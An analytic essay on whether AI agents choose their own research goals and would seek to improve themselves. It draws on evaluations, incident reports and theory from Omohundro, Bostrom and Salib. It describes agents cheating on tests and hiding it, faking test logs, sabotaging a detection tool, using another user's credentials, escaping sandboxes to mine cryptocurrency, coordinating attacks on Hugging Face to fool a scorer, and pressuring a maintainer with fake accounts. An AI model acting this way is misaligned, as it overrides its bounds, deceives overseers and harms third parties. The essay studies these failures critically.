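Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built InnovationEval to test whether a model can make a discovery comparable to a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each worked with 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. They had to invent a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

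Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of that gain, but it made training much slower. The figure was 15 per cent when adjusted for training time and limited to the parts of the method that the task allowed, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

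Both models also made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the good ones. This can raise the reported score even when the method has not improved. If the scores of identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

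Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO, without mentioning SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO and abandoned it after several experiments went badly. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

People fixed both the objective and the measure in InnovationEval, so the agents failed at a task that did not require them to select a goal in the fourth sense. The quality of the feedback likely explains the contrast with the 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's test. An agent can time a piece of code in moments and get nearly the same result twice, but it learns whether a training technique works only from long, noisy runs, and it can do only a few of them. It then has to judge which ideas to test and which disappointing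 results to ignore. InnovationEval compared the models with a single human discovery, so the percentages could be quite different for another discovery. Owen and Bye also stress how fast models have improved at such work over the past year.

### Deciding what would answer a question

Kirgis and colleagues left more of the decisions to the agent. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent to write a publishable paper on each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, credits for graphics processors, and full access to the web. The original papers had not yet been published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The human researchers who wrote each original then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

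Anonymous peer review, which the team could have used instead, is a noisy measure. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the acceptances.

| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
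| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had done all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken. They then tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, got negative results and dropped the ideas. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with hours to spare and more than half the model budget unspent.

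People had supplied the question, but the agents had to decide what evidence would settle it, and they did this badly. In the example of the programming model, choosing a measure of success determined what "better" meant. Here, an agent that accepted a tiny dataset as a fair test had in effect replaced a hard question with an easier one. A person who assigns an open-ended question also delegates some goal selection, because the assistant has to work out what would count as an answer.

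The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviewers raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The models were thus reasonably good at recognising weak research but bad at deciding what to do about it. This is fairly convenient for a laboratory that wants to keep people in charge of direction, because AI can help with reviewing while people decide when to start again.

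The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same faults, so the choice of model or agent software is unlikely to explain them.

### Choosing between ideas

Anthropic has more favourable evidence on models' judgement. Its researchers found 129 moments in real working sessions when a colleague had made a wrong choice and later corrected it. They showed Claude the session up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's suggestion or the person's choice was better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and its best in April 2026 won 64 per cent.

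This shows improvement between models, but Anthropic says it isn't a fair comparison with people, because it picked moments where the person had chosen badly. A model could improve on people's bad choices two times in three and still choose worse than they usually do. The decisions were also local, such as where to look next for the cause of a crash. Being good at those is different from knowing which of two projects is worth six months of work.

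To test that second skill, someone would have to fund both projects and compare the results years later. This would be slow and very expensive, so evidence about research taste will probably stay weak for some time.

None of the tests described here requires a model to survey a field and decide what people should want from it. They also provide no evidence about the fifth degree of goal selection, because how much of the work a system does, or how well it does it, does not show whether it has an aim of its own.

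### By design or because models are weak

People might still choose the objectives of AI research because they have decided that they should, or because AI is not yet good enough to do it. As models improve, a laboratory that chooses its own objectives on principle will continue to do so even when a model would choose better ones, but a laboratory that does so only because models are not yet good enough will hand the choice over as soon as that saves time.

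Anthropic's account mostly fits the second explanation. It compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. A junior engineer fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one finds out why a network slows down under load, and the most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. In this comparison, choosing objectives is the last stage, and Claude has not reached it yet. Anthropic describes research taste and judgement as a human advantage "for now", and suggests that AI may eventually acquire taste, as it did the ability to explain jokes.

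At OpenAI, people set research priorities, judge ideas and results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which is meant to work under human supervision. It writes that whether to go further must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic decisions. These are statements of intention, and they have not yet been tested where it matters most, with a model that is clearly better than the staff at choosing research questions.

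Both explanations are probably true of different decisions. A company has reasons to leave release decisions to its executives however well a model would decide, including that the executives answer for the consequences. It has no similar reason to have people choose between two training experiments. Laboratories already let agents make that choice when a score is available, and will probably do so in harder cases as the agents improve. The division is therefore likely to break down first in the middle of the research cycle, where choosing a sub-problem is hard to distinguish from choosing the objective, and last at the decision to adopt or deploy.

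Researchers and commentators disagree about how soon this could happen. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The trend is too short to extrapolate reliably, and the agents' failures on open-ended questions are a reason to expect the last part of automation to take longer than the first. Anthropic also acknowledges that more data and computing might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, although it considers a general stall in progress unlikely.

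Faster research gives laboratories that rely on their models' poor research taste less time to prepare a rule for when it improves. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. As Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress has to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. If models would have needed four years to acquire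 good research taste at the old pace, they would need two at double the pace, leaving these laboratories half as long to prepare.

The division can also weaken gradually without anyone deciding to end it. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so each researcher will steer far more work than before even if Claude never develops good taste. Researchers will then have more decisions to make and less time for each. Suppose a researcher chooses ten experiments a month and spends two hours on each choice. If agents can run eighty, the same twenty hours allow fifteen minutes per choice. The researcher could ask for fewer experiments, but it will often be easier to let an agent draw up a shortlist and approve the top choices. Like the managers who always accept a tool's recommendation, such a researcher formally sets the goals,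 but the agent has most of the influence over them.

At Anthropic, software already selects which records of AI agents' activity people review. According to IT之家, the company's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person. This filtering may well be sensible, because most flagged records are presumably harmless. But if laboratories filter research ideas in the same way, the people who set the objectives will choose from a list that AI has already narrowed.

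A laboratory that wants to keep goal selection separate from capability improvement would have to make this a rule before its models are good enough that following the rule puts it at a disadvantage. It could name the decisions that require a person, such as changing a measure or starting a new line of research, and limit how many each person makes in a week. It could also record who first proposed each objective and how often people rejected an agent's proposal. If rejections fell towards zero, the laboratory would know that either its agents had become very good at guessing what people want or people had stopped making the choices themselves.

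## Goals that coding agents take up without being asked

Coding agents occasionally do things that nobody requested. Such an action is evidence of an unrequested goal only to the extent that the task doesn't explain it. An agent that breaks into a server to finish its task has chosen a terrible method, but it may have no goal beyond the task.

### Extra changes

A coding agent asked to fix one bug may also rename variables, add tests and rewrite a neighboring function. This is very weak evidence that it has a separate aim. Requests leave a lot unsaid, and many people who ask for a fix would also welcome a test, so the agent has to guess how much the request covers. If it guesses too broadly, it has made a mistake about scope, which falls under the second of the five degrees of goal selection, choosing steps, or the third if the agent turns tidying up into a project of its own.

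Some unrequested actions serve no purpose. The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI released in August 2024, ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. In one run, it saved a copy of its model after every training update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. In another, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person stepped in. The relaunching came from a badly written program, and nothing in the episode suggests that the system had a goal of copying itself.

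### Gaming the score

Reward hacking is better evidence, because the agent works against the purpose of its assignment and often has enough information to detect this. In an early case from 2025, some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive of self-rewriting coding agents, faked logs of tests they had never run. When the developers added a check for this, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the check relied on, although its instructions forbade that.

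In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber skills. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five of the leading models tested had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The denials suggest that the models had not merely misread the rules, since a model that had would have less reason to hide what it did. They are not conclusive, because models also give unreliable accounts of their honest work.

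An agent that cheats in this way replaces its developers' measure with an easier one, so in effect it reaches the fourth degree. But it is still pursuing the high score that training rewarded.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues tested whether learning to cheat changes a model's behaviour elsewhere.

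1. They took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. In another version, they put hints in the prompt.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme, choosing tasks that they knew a model could cheat on.
3. They tested it in other situations, for example by asking about its goals or giving it work on safety research.

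The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour worsened on all the misconduct tests, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in any of those ways. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12 per cent of cases. When they asked what its goals were, half of its responses contained reasoning about concealing harmful aims.

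Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. That result is arguably worse than no improvement, because a developer who tested only the chat version would see nothing wrong. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating in the first place. (MONA would remove some of the incentive to cheat.)

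In the most informative remedy, the researchers changed one line of the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable. The model then cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Since the model was earning rewards for the same acts, the acts alone can't have caused the misconduct. It seems to have depended on whether cheating broke the rules. In the text that models learn from, people who break rules to get ahead often lie and sabotage too, so a model that learns to act like such a person may pick up those other traits.

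The researchers taught the model to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a commercial model would do the same. But of these findings, the sabotage is the closest to the fifth degree of goal selection, because it appeared in a new setting, gained the model nothing there, and damaged its assigned task.

### Taking time, access and computing power

The AI Scientist also gave an early example of an agent taking more of a resource than it was allowed. Its developers had limited how long an experiment could run. When some experiments took too long, the system edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The assignment easily explains why the system sought more time, and the limit was in code that it could edit. But a time limit that an agent can change bounds its goal only while the agent leaves the limit in place.

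In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 needed to log in to a service to finish a task but had no credentials. It searched for some, found a token that it knew belonged to another user, and used it without asking. Anthropic described the case in the model's system card, a report on tests and known faults that it published with the model in February 2026.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a coding agent from researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba. ROME learned by reinforcement learning in many sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep an agent's commands from affecting anything outside. During training, the company's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, which the team traced to the agent's own commands. ROME had probed the internal network and diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining, though none of its tasks called for either.

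The assigned task explains the cryptocurrency mining much less well than it explains why an agent would seek more time to finish an experiment, because mining does not help to repair a program. The agent might have been gathering resources for later use, or it might have been trying commands at random during training and happened on a familiar sequence from its training text. The developers treated the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning. Evidence that the agent tried to spend or keep what it mined would help to tell these explanations apart, but the developers' account contains none.

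### Seven hundred agents and an imaginary judge

In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can exploit a specified flaw in a program. An agent shows success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw does not lead to the flag, and the instructions said that any other route would count as failure. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a place to exchange messages, and some 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

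Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the research paper behind the benchmark and believed that a second program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI was not using such a program, but the agents spent most of the next few days trying to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding out how the program worked.

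Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
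| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them, was also one of the two models behind the attack. It ran about 5 per cent of the agents, and an internal research model that the investigators call "highly persistent" ran the rest. Even allowing for many errors, the top entries in the table suggest that the agents were trying to pass their test.

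Other details fit the same explanation. The busiest coordinator on the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in its own test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying their own records, but in every case the investigators saw, the purpose was to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people.

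The agents' generosity fits less well. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances to learn something for the others. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many of the volunteers believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose by helping. Another agent removed its own experiment minutes before submitting because the risk to its score looked too high. A researcher at OpenAI suggested that training to cooperate with other agents might explain the helpfulness, but the investigators were not allowed to pursue this.

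Most of the agents' aims therefore reached the third degree, since the agents chose sub-problems that served an assigned test. The coordinator went somewhat further by choosing sub-problems for others. It sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The project also outlasted individual assignments. The agent that founded the board left its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer became the coordinator. The project could continue without any single agent holding a lasting goal, because the goal was written down where the next agent would find it.

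The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One explained why it was continuing anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it." Ethical doubts occasionally had an effect. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, which the agent proposing it then dropped. But more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board during the attack joined it. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, although its task did not include Hugging Face either.

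Scale probably mattered as much as motive. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would ever start a message board. With 20,000 agents running, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 86 per cent

and the rest only have to find it. A test of a few hundred separate runs would most likely miss the behaviour. A laboratory that runs its research with large numbers of agents therefore learns less than it might hope from the conduct of one agent at a time.

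### Attacks on people outside the test

Later the same month, UK AISI ran a similar test. It asked models to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with safety filters off and internet access deliberately left on. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of those runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of Mythos 5's 43. If both counts cover the same tests, the other models had one such run out of 79.

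In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI knows of no resulting harm. The institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, treats the attack as the model's way of solving the challenge and leaves open whether the model understood that the people were real.

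The institute then rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran it repeatedly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned, as it had in July, that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

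If Mythos 5 had attacked because it honestly believed that nobody was there, that instruction should have made a difference. The belief looks more like an excuse that the model produces once an attack would help. However, the targets in the replays really were simulated, so a model that disbelieved the instruction would have been right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, because the model drew the same conclusion in July, when it was false. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

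Anthropic had found four earlier incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in tests by one partner, which told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and then connected it to the internet by mistake. In those tests, Claude had more reason to believe it was in a simulation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which suggests that such incidents are rare. However, four in 481 million is not comparable to nine in 43, because most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no outside system to attack, whereas Mythos 5 had a hard task and an open connection.

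Mythos 5 did all this to find a flag, as the institute had asked. It chose steps, which is only the second degree of goal selection. It harmed third parties because nothing effectively limited which steps it would take.

### The newest models

Newer Claude models attacked less often in UK AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both could contribute, but the improvement may disappear in ordinary use if awareness explains most of it.

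In its safety overview, OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In late September, however, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Both findings may be correct, because a model can improve on average and still get worse in one type of situation. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

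The tests most relevant to separating goal selection from capability work place a model in a simulated AI laboratory and check whether it sabotages safety research. An agent with a lasting interest in more powerful or less constrained AI would have a motive to do so. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 started any sabotage unprompted, although it couldn't rule out that they had recognised the test. When sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it roughly twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

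### Zeal, imitation or a lasting goal

These findings have three competing explanations, which make different predictions. If an agent is over-zealous about a bounded task, it should drop an unauthorised project once the project stops helping with that task. If it is imitating people, its behaviour should depend on the role the situation suggests and on what others around it are doing. If it has a lasting goal, it should favour the same outcome across unrelated assignments, even when that makes it worse at them.

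Zeal explains most of what Mythos 5 and the ExploitGym agents did. Imitation explains much of the rest, including why a single line about cheating changed a model's conduct elsewhere. It may also explain why some agents justified an attack by pointing out that their peers had joined. The two explanations are easy to combine, because a model under pressure from an impossible task has also been trained on many stories about clever people who beat a rigged test.

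None of the 2026 incidents requires a lasting goal to explain it. Anthropic's experiment shows that training can produce something close to one, at least when researchers are testing whether it can. ROME's mining remains unexplained. The incidents are also poor tests for lasting goals, because each agent had only one assignment, and its behaviour there can't show what it would have favoured on another. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

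Writers on AI risk have long argued that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and avoid interference. For the ExploitGym agents, a test with a budget and an end point was enough. Separating goal selection from capability improvement relies on bounded goals to limit what an improver will do. In July, the bounds limited how long the agents kept going but did little to limit what they did in that time. Developers could reduce the pressure on agents to behave this way by giving them credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. This would be especially useful in AI research, where many ideas don't work and an honest negative result is valuable.

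### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to measure what an agent wants instead of arguing about it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a proposed goal predicts an agent's choices. The goal is expressed as a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. For every average score that an agent could achieve, the method finds the most random behaviour that would achieve it. It then takes whichever of these behaviours best predicts the agent's choices and measures how much better it predicts them than random guessing. Intuitively, this captures how unlikely it is that the agent's performance on the goal is an accident.

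Suppose that an agent facing an impossible task has four options: report failure, ask for help, keep trying, or tamper with the scorer. Only tampering raises its score, and it tampers 90 per cent of the time. The most random behaviour with the same average score gives tampering a probability of 0.9 and each other option 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.033. Measured in bits, the result is

0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.033) − log₂(0.25) = 1.37 bits

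An agent that tampered every time would score the maximum of 2 bits, and one that chose at random would score 0. An agent that never tampered would still score about 0.42 bits, because consistently avoiding a goal is also predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative sign to the scores of agents that do worse than chance.

The result would still be 1.37 bits if the proposed goal were "tamper with scorers whenever possible" instead of "get a high score". The two goals predict the same choices in this situation, so no measurement taken there can tell them apart. A tester needs a situation where the predictions differ, such as a task that the agent can easily solve honestly. Tampering is unnecessary for a high score on that task, but an agent whose goal is to tamper will still do it. The method can therefore detect a lasting goal only if someone has thought of the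 goal and built situations in which it would show.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal it has been given. One task is to build a tower from blocks whose heights the model can measure only roughly. The researchers tested the component skills separately, estimated how well a model with those skills could do, and compared that estimate with the model's actual performance. As an invented example, suppose guessing would score 40 points, a model with these skills should score 90, and the model scores 70. It has then used (70 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40), or 60 per cent, of its potential. Most of the tested models fell short of full effort, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately. Because the method measures effort towards an assigned goal, it would not reveal a goal that a model took up without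 being asked.

### Measuring goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original instructions over time. In a 2025 technical report, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated trading business and exposed them to competing goals. In some tests, an agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means and then return to the original one. They measured drift by comparing the agent's choices with those of an agent that faced no such pressure. In a simplified version of this measure, if the agent without pressure spends 90 per cent of its funds on the assigned goal and the other spends 60 per cent, the drift is 30 percentage points.

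All of the agents drifted more when the work was long and changeable and when others pressed them to change course, although some kept to their goals far better than the rest. This is probably because an agent becomes more inclined to continue the patterns in its record of past actions as that record grows, rather than because it has a hidden aim. An agent that has spent a long time making money as a means to another goal can end up making money out of habit, which turns an instrumental goal into a final one without any change to the model's weights.

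The newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) mostly held to their goals under direct pressure. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued in the same direction. UK AISI similarly found that Mythos Preview would continue sabotage but not start it. Something roughly similar happened on the ExploitGym message board, where newcomers read what the others were doing and joined in.

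Automated research depends on notes that agents keep from earlier assignments, but these notes can carry over old aims. A laboratory could check for this by starting two copies of the same model on the next assignment, giving one the old notes and the other only a summary that a person has checked. If only the first copy keeps returning to an abandoned project, the aim is in the notes, and the laboratory can delete it. If both copies do, the aim is more likely to be in the model, and new instructions may not remove it.

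## Whether a goal-directed agent would want to improve itself

The second half of the separation would deny agents with lasting goals the means to improve themselves. This precaution achieves little if such an agent would not use those means anyway. But if the agent would use them at the first opportunity, the precaution has to work even when the agent tries to get around it.

### The standard argument

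Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that systems that pursue goals will tend to improve themselves unless something counteracts the tendency. Such a system compares actions by how far they advance its goals. Most actions help once, but becoming more capable helps with everything the system does afterwards. For a machine whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible, finding a better way to choose moves may win thousands more games than finding a single better move.

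Omohundro also argued that almost any such system will protect its goals, because it uses its present goals to judge every action, including changing those goals. He compared this to someone deciding whether to try crack cocaine, who might be blissful as an addict but doesn't want that life now.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) qualified the argument. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive", since people file tax returns without feeling any drive to do so. An agent has a reason to improve itself, but other reasons can outweigh it. Improvement takes time and effort, and an agent may not need much intelligence of its own, such as when it has reliable expert advice. The sea squirt larva, for instance, digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock for life. Bostrom was confident that an agent would value improvement very highly in one special case, where its goals are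 fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it liked.

The argument therefore depends on the agent's goals, on how long it will pursue them, and on its opportunities. Suppose an agent can spend 10 hours making itself 20 per cent faster. For two jobs, the total time would be

40-hour job: 10 + 40 ÷ 1.2 = 43 hours
400-hour job: 10 + 400 ÷ 1.2 = 343 hours

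The 10-hour improvement is worth making only if more than 60 hours of work remain. An agent with a week's assignment should usually skip it, but one that will run a warehouse for years should almost always make it.

A modest target doesn't remove the incentive by itself. Bostrom's example is an agent told to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep recounting them, becoming very slightly more certain each time that there are 32. Without a budget, a deadline or a penalty for effort, it never has a reason to stop gathering resources for further checks.

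Philosophers have also questioned how general the tendency is. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* considers an agent with randomly selected desires and concludes that it has at most a 50% chance of choosing to enhance its own cognition. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out a gap in the parallel argument about self-preservation. Agents can have several goals, and what serves one may not serve the whole set. A warehouse agent might want to ship orders quickly and to do only what its owners have authorised. Secretly retraining itself would help with the first goal and defeat the second.

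These are good reasons not to assume that every goal-directed agent would want to improve itself. They are less reassuring about the agents companies want to build, because developers don't choose goals at random. They train agents to do well at long, difficult tasks, where extra capability usually helps.

### Salib's objection

Omohundro's two tendencies can conflict, because an improved agent may no longer pursue the same goals. The legal scholar Peter Salib uses this conflict to argue that most AIs able to improve themselves would choose not to. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) starts from the usual reasons for people to fear AI that is more capable than they are, and argues that a less capable AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable one. Salib allows that words like "fear" may be metaphors here, since the agent only has to act as if it were afraid.

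Suppose a paperclip-making AI builds a more capable one. If the new AI has a different goal, such as collecting steel, it may dismantle its maker's hardware for the metal. The first AI could instead give the new one a copy of its own objective. But if that objective counts only the paperclips a system makes itself, the first AI has built a stronger competitor.

The first AI could avoid this by having a single scoring program reward both systems for the same paperclips. Salib argues that this would also fail, because training often produces a goal that was only correlated with reward, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, developers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key, and the AI learned to value the keys. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, the first paperclip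 AI may have come to value bending wire, while its successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value that instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but from the first AI's point of view it wastes metal that could have been bent.

In Salib's example, being able to copy its coded objective exactly gives an AI little advantage over people here, because the goals it actually pursues are spread across billions of weights, and it may understand them no better than its makers do. Modifying itself instead of building a separate successor doesn't help either. As Salib wrote in reply to readers who raised this, the modified version would want to keep its new goals.

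Whether an AI acts on this danger depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving AI, and giving an improved AI its own goals. Salib expected them to arrive in that order, because each seems to require most of what the previous one does, plus more. When he was writing, GPT-4 could already explain the risk but wasn't very good at machine-learning research. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would stop and work on alignment before improving itself, so Salib predicted that progress would level off around human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

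AI progress has sped up, and AI does much of the work behind it. This shows that AI can speed up AI research without anyone first solving the problem that Salib expected to make it hesitate, which is how to improve an AI while keeping its goals intact. It doesn't refute Salib's argument, because people assign the work and the models may have no lasting goals to lose.

### When the gamble pays

Salib and the standard argument disagree about a gamble, and a short calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let V₀ be the value, by the agent's present goals, of staying as it is. Let V₁ be the value of a successor that keeps those goals, V_L the value of one that loses them, and p the chance that it keeps them. Improvement pays if

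p × V₁ + (1 − p) × V_L > V₀

which, as long as V₁ is larger than V_L, is the same as

p > (V₀ − V_L) ÷ (V₁ − V_L)

The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| The agent's position | V₀ | V₁ | V_L | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing poorly as it is | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Doing well as it is | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Doing poorly, but even a successor with other goals would be of some use | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
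| Has a vast goal and has barely begun | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Has a bounded task that it can already finish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Salib's conclusion fits an agent that is already doing well, since it would need to be almost 90 per cent sure of keeping its goals before improving itself. In Bostrom's special case, an agent with a vast goal should accept a 2 per cent chance of success. An agent with a bounded task that it can already finish has nothing to gain from improving itself, whatever the odds. Salib's argument is therefore least reassuring about agents with open-ended goals, which the second half of the separation is meant to restrain.

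Repeated improvement makes the gamble worse. If each round has a 95 per cent chance of preserving the agent's goals, ten rounds have a chance of

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

That is still enough for the agent in the first row but not for the agent in the second, which would have accepted a single round at 95 per cent. An agent that looks only one step ahead could therefore accept every round of a series it would have refused as a whole.

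### Keeping goals through an upgrade

One objection to Salib is that many improvements don't change an agent's goals, such as running on faster hardware, writing better tools or making more copies of itself. Salib answers that copies may compete with one another, and that a mind running at enormous speed might develop different priorities. He concedes that better hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, but expects the agent to need complex physical projects, perhaps including a chip factory, that people would have a good chance of noticing. That expectation looks dated, because ROME, Alibaba's coding agent, diverted existing graphics processors.

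An agent could also assign its copies a single task and delete them when they finish, leaving them little time to become rivals. For improvements like these, p may be close to 1, in which case Salib's argument is weak.

Salib's argument is also weaker for agents that take their goals from written instructions. Such an agent can give its prompt and notes to a stronger model, which will pursue the same goal about as faithfully as it follows any other instruction. The ExploitGym agents similarly passed on their project through notes. The difficulty Salib describes arises when the goal is in the weights and nobody has written it down.

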